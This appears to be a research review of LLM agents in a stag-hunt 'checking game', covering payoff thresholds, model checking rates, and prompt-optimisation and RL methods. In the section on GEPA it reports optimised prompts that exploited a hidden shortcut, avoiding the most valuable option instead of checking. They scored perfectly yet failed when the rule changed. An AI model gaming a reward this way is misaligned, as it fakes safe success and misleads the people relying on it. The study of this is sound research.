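Malenfant assumes that agents answer the easy question correctly, pass on accurate warnings and choose the right option only if warned. With a checking cost of 0.10, an agent's own payoffs are then:

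| | Teammate checks | Teammate does local work |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent checks** | h = 0.55 | g = −0.10 |
| **Agent does local work** | c = 0.50 | m = 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt in which checking corresponds to hunting and local work to foraging. An agent that checks alone pays 0.10 and receives no warning, while its teammate earns 0.35 for local work and 0.15 for a correct choice. The threshold is

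p* = (0.35 + 0.10) / ((0.55 − 0.50) + (0.35 + 0.10)) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90

An agent loses 0.05 if it alone switches from mutual checking to local work, and 0.45 if it alone switches from mutual local work to checking. It should therefore check only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that its teammate will too. This makes local work risk-dominant, although mutual checking gives each agent a payoff 0.20 higher.

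### Two cutoffs as the cost rises

If checking costs k, each agent gets 0.65 − k when both check, and an agent that checks alone gets −k. The other two payoffs stay the same, so the threshold is 0.70 + 2k. The threshold is high even when checking is free, because an agent that checks gives up the 0.35 for local work. It equals the running example's 0.80 when k = 0.05 and reaches 1 when k = 0.15.

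When the cost of a check is above 0.15, an agent earns more from local work even if its teammate is certain to check, so mutual checking is no longer an equilibrium. Both agents still earn more from mutual checking than from mutual local work until the cost reaches 0.30, so the game between these cutoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 0.20, for example, two checkers earn 0.45 each and two local workers earn 0.35 each, but a local worker paired with a checker earns 0.50. A model that checks in this range is following the joint payoff, or a concern for its teammate's safety, rather than equilibrium reasoning.

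The table shows how often five models checked, with 45 games at each cost.

| Cost | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.70 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 48.9% | 55.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 100.0% | 96.7% | 58.9% | 42.2% | 27.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 47.8% | 38.9% | 26.7% |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 52.2% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
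| 0.20 | none | 77.8% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | none | 80.0% | 55.6% | 41.1% | 24.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | none | 70.0% | 45.6% | 7.8% | 20.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.35 | none | 44.4% | 35.6% | 2.2% | 25.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | none | 4.4% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 24.4% | 0.0% |

Sol and Opus often checked at costs of 0.20 and 0.25, where a selfish agent never would. The lower cutoff still seems to have mattered, because both models checked much less once the cost passed 0.15. At a cost of 0.20, Sol's results imply that partial cooperation gave each agent an average payoff of about 0.33, compared with 0.35 if neither had ever checked and 0.45 if both always had.

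The other models' rates are harder to interpret. Muse never earned the reward for local work at any cost. As the cost rose, it failed more often to answer in the required format, and the scoring counted a missing first action as a decision not to check. Nemotron also gave fewer valid answers as the cost rose. Fable switched cleanly to local work, but its pairs never succeeded, even when checking was free, because the information rarely led to a correct final choice.

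Larger teams make checking riskier, because everyone must choose correctly to earn the team reward. At a cost of 0.10, the required chance that each teammate checks rises from 0.90 in a pair to 0.95 in a team of three, 0.97 in a team of five and 0.99 in a team of ten. Across these team sizes, Opus's checking rate fell from 90.0 to 74.1, 38.2 and 14.7 per cent, which is consistent with responding to this risk. Sol still checked 96.0 per cent of the time in teams of ten. If nine teammates each check independently at that rate, all of them check only about 69 per cent of the time, which is too low for a selfish agent to benefit from checking.

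### The same payoffs with a scripted teammate

In a second experiment, Malenfant removed the uncertainty about the teammate by scripting it to check, post a correct warning and use any warning it received. The prompt gave the agent its own payoff from each action and the instruction to maximise that payoff. Malenfant varied the checking cost and the agent's share of the team reward, and collected 3,015 decisions from each model.

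With a cost of 0.20 and equal shares, the agent's payoff was 0.45 for checking and 0.50 for local work, the same as in the full game when the teammate checks. The last column of the table combines this setting with eight others in which checking also gave the agent 0.05 less than local work.

| Model | Checked in the full game at cost 0.20 | Checked beside a scripted teammate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.8% | 0.0% |
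| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 14.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 53.3% | 66.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 31.1% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 1.1% | 99.8% |

Every model answered at least 99.7 per cent of the questions about the payoffs correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain these choices. In one of these cases, Fable wrote that it would "not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Sol and Nemotron never checked when checking lowered their own payoff, and almost always checked when doing so clearly raised it.

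A model's checking rate in the full game is therefore a poor measure of how cooperative the model is in general. Sol and Fable swapped ranks when the prompt changed, even though the payoffs were comparable. The full game's prompt apparently included the goal of helping the group avoid unsafe choices, since several rewritten versions repeat that goal. This could explain why Sol kept checking in the full game at costs where a selfish agent would stop.

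### Better prompts and a shortcut

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its scored attempts and rewrites its instructions. Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but its checking rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent.

In the main version of the game, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one. This isn't in the prompt, but it can be inferred from the scores over many games. All three of Muse's optimised prompts used this shortcut, telling agents to avoid the most valuable option and choose the next one. Two agents that do this can each get 0.35 for local work, 0.15 for a correct choice and 0.50 for team success. That total of 1.00 is almost twice what each gets when both check, so the optimiser had found the better policy for the reward it was given.

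The shortcut failed when Malenfant kept the prompts fixed and changed the hidden rule. Team success fell to 12.5 per cent when an option's value no longer predicted whether it was unsafe, and to zero when the least valuable option was always the unsafe one. Opus reached 100 per cent success with each of its three optimised prompts, but two of those prompts relied on the shortcut and failed in the same way when the rule changed. The third included an instruction to check and kept working under every rule. Some other gains also came from checking. OLMo3.1-32B, an open-weight model, improved from 27.3 to 91.1 per cent success while checking 98.4 per cent of the time.

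Some comparisons with unoptimised models are unreliable. Opus checked 90.0 per cent of the time in the original runs but never in the runs where value didn't predict danger, even though an agent can't tell these versions apart before it decides. Something else must have differed between the runs, most likely the wording of the prompt.

Malenfant's method, CREDIT, is designed to prevent the shortcut. It trains on sets of four games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can succeed in all four. It also compares each check with what would have happened without it. With three CREDIT prompts each, Muse and Opus checked and succeeded in every test game under all three hidden rules. The three smaller models still failed in most games of the main version. OLMo-7B's success rate rose from 1.2 to 42.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points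 across three prompts. It checked 99.0 per cent of the time but often failed to use the warnings.

One of Muse's CREDIT prompts contains the standard argument for payoff dominance. It compares the payoffs of 0.55 and 0.35, states that checking is the better reply when the other agent checks, and instructs the agent always to check. Because both agents receive the same prompt, neither risks checking alone, and the threshold of 0.90 no longer prevents them from checking.

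Always checking can also be wasteful. When the least valuable option is the unsafe one, agents can choose the most valuable option without checking and earn 1.00 each. Opus agents with CREDIT prompts still checked every time and earned 0.55.

### Prompt optimisation in two coordination games

An appendix gives results for both methods in other games with two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B. In Minimum Effort, a version of the weakest-link game, low effort is risk-dominant and high effort is payoff-dominant. The Stag Hunt is less standard, because whether players should take the risky action depends on a stated condition that changes between games. The table gives the average rate of the best coordinated play over three runs, with the standard deviation.

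| Game | Model | Original prompt | GEPA | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Effort | Qwen3-4B | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 33.3 ± 57.7% |
| Minimum Effort | OLMo-7B | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 99.5 ± 0.9% | 65.4 ± 56.6% |
| Stag Hunt | Qwen3-4B | 83.3 ± 1.2% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| Stag Hunt | OLMo-7B | 55.2 ± 5.7% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 99.0 ± 1.8% |

The Minimum Effort prompts were optimised for the agent's own payoff, and the Stag Hunt prompts for the group's welfare. OLMo improved about as much in the Stag Hunt when the prompts were optimised for its own payoff instead, from 53.9 per cent to 97.7 per cent with GEPA and 98.7 per cent with CREDIT.

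Results in Minimum Effort vary widely because runs either succeeded or failed completely. With CREDIT, Qwen reached the high-effort equilibrium in one run out of three, and the figures for OLMo are consistent with two successes and one failure. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, especially since GEPA did better than CREDIT for OLMo and worse for Qwen.

The Stag Hunt results are less informative about equilibrium selection. Even when teams played nearly perfectly, they met the game's separate success criterion only about a quarter of the time, probably because the stated condition seldom called for a joint hunt. The models may mainly have learned from the optimised prompts which action to take under each condition.

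### Training a model towards an equilibrium

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B for a set of classic games that included the stag hunt and Battle of the Sexes. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Some questions tested whether it understood the payoffs. In others, it was given its partner's choice and had to pick the action that fits a specified solution, such as a Nash equilibrium. A second language model rated each player's behaviour from 0 to 10.

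In a stag hunt, the model learns from the questions about a partner's choice to match that choice. Both equilibria satisfy that rule, so the model still has to estimate how likely an unknown partner is to hunt. Huh and Mohapatra's prompts can also include a goal such as maximum social welfare, which favours joint hunting, but then the developer has selected the equilibrium. Their agents could also exchange messages before acting, which gives them another way to settle on an equilibrium.

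Malenfant trained small models on the checking game in a similar way. Imitating scripted games raised SmolLM3-3B's team success from 0.9 to 64.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points over three runs. Reinforcement learning alone left team success near its starting level. But 85 per cent of the reward in the reinforcement learning came from matching a scripted action, so the result doesn't show what the model would learn from the game's own payoffs.

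### Reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) did train models on their own payoffs, but in social dilemmas rather than a team task. In a social dilemma, each player has a short-term reason to act selfishly even if the other cooperates. The three games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, one of which let the players talk.

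Several open-weight models tended to cooperate at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning made them greedy in all three games. The trained agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that cooperated too readily. In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and labelled the actions A and B to guard against recall.

Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result. Ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage, while Advantage Alignment uses

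own advantage + β × γ × partner's advantage × S

Here S is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose β × γ = 0.5, and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent has been doing well, with S = 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and training encourages cooperation. If S = −2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × (−2) × 3 = −4, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help partners only while the relationship is going well.

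Agents trained this way earned higher joint payoffs and resisted exploitation by greedy partners. The method needs the partner's rewards only during training.

The greedy results don't carry over directly to stag hunts, where the better action depends on how often the partner hunts. Suppose two copies of a model learned from their own payoffs in the checking game at a cost of 0.10. Sol checked 98.9 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold of 90 per cent, so training should make it check more often. Muse checked 47.8 per cent of the time and should learn to stop. At a cost of 0.20, both should learn to stop, because checking is then never the better reply. Ordinary training usually led to hare in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, which could also be because the models started below the threshold.
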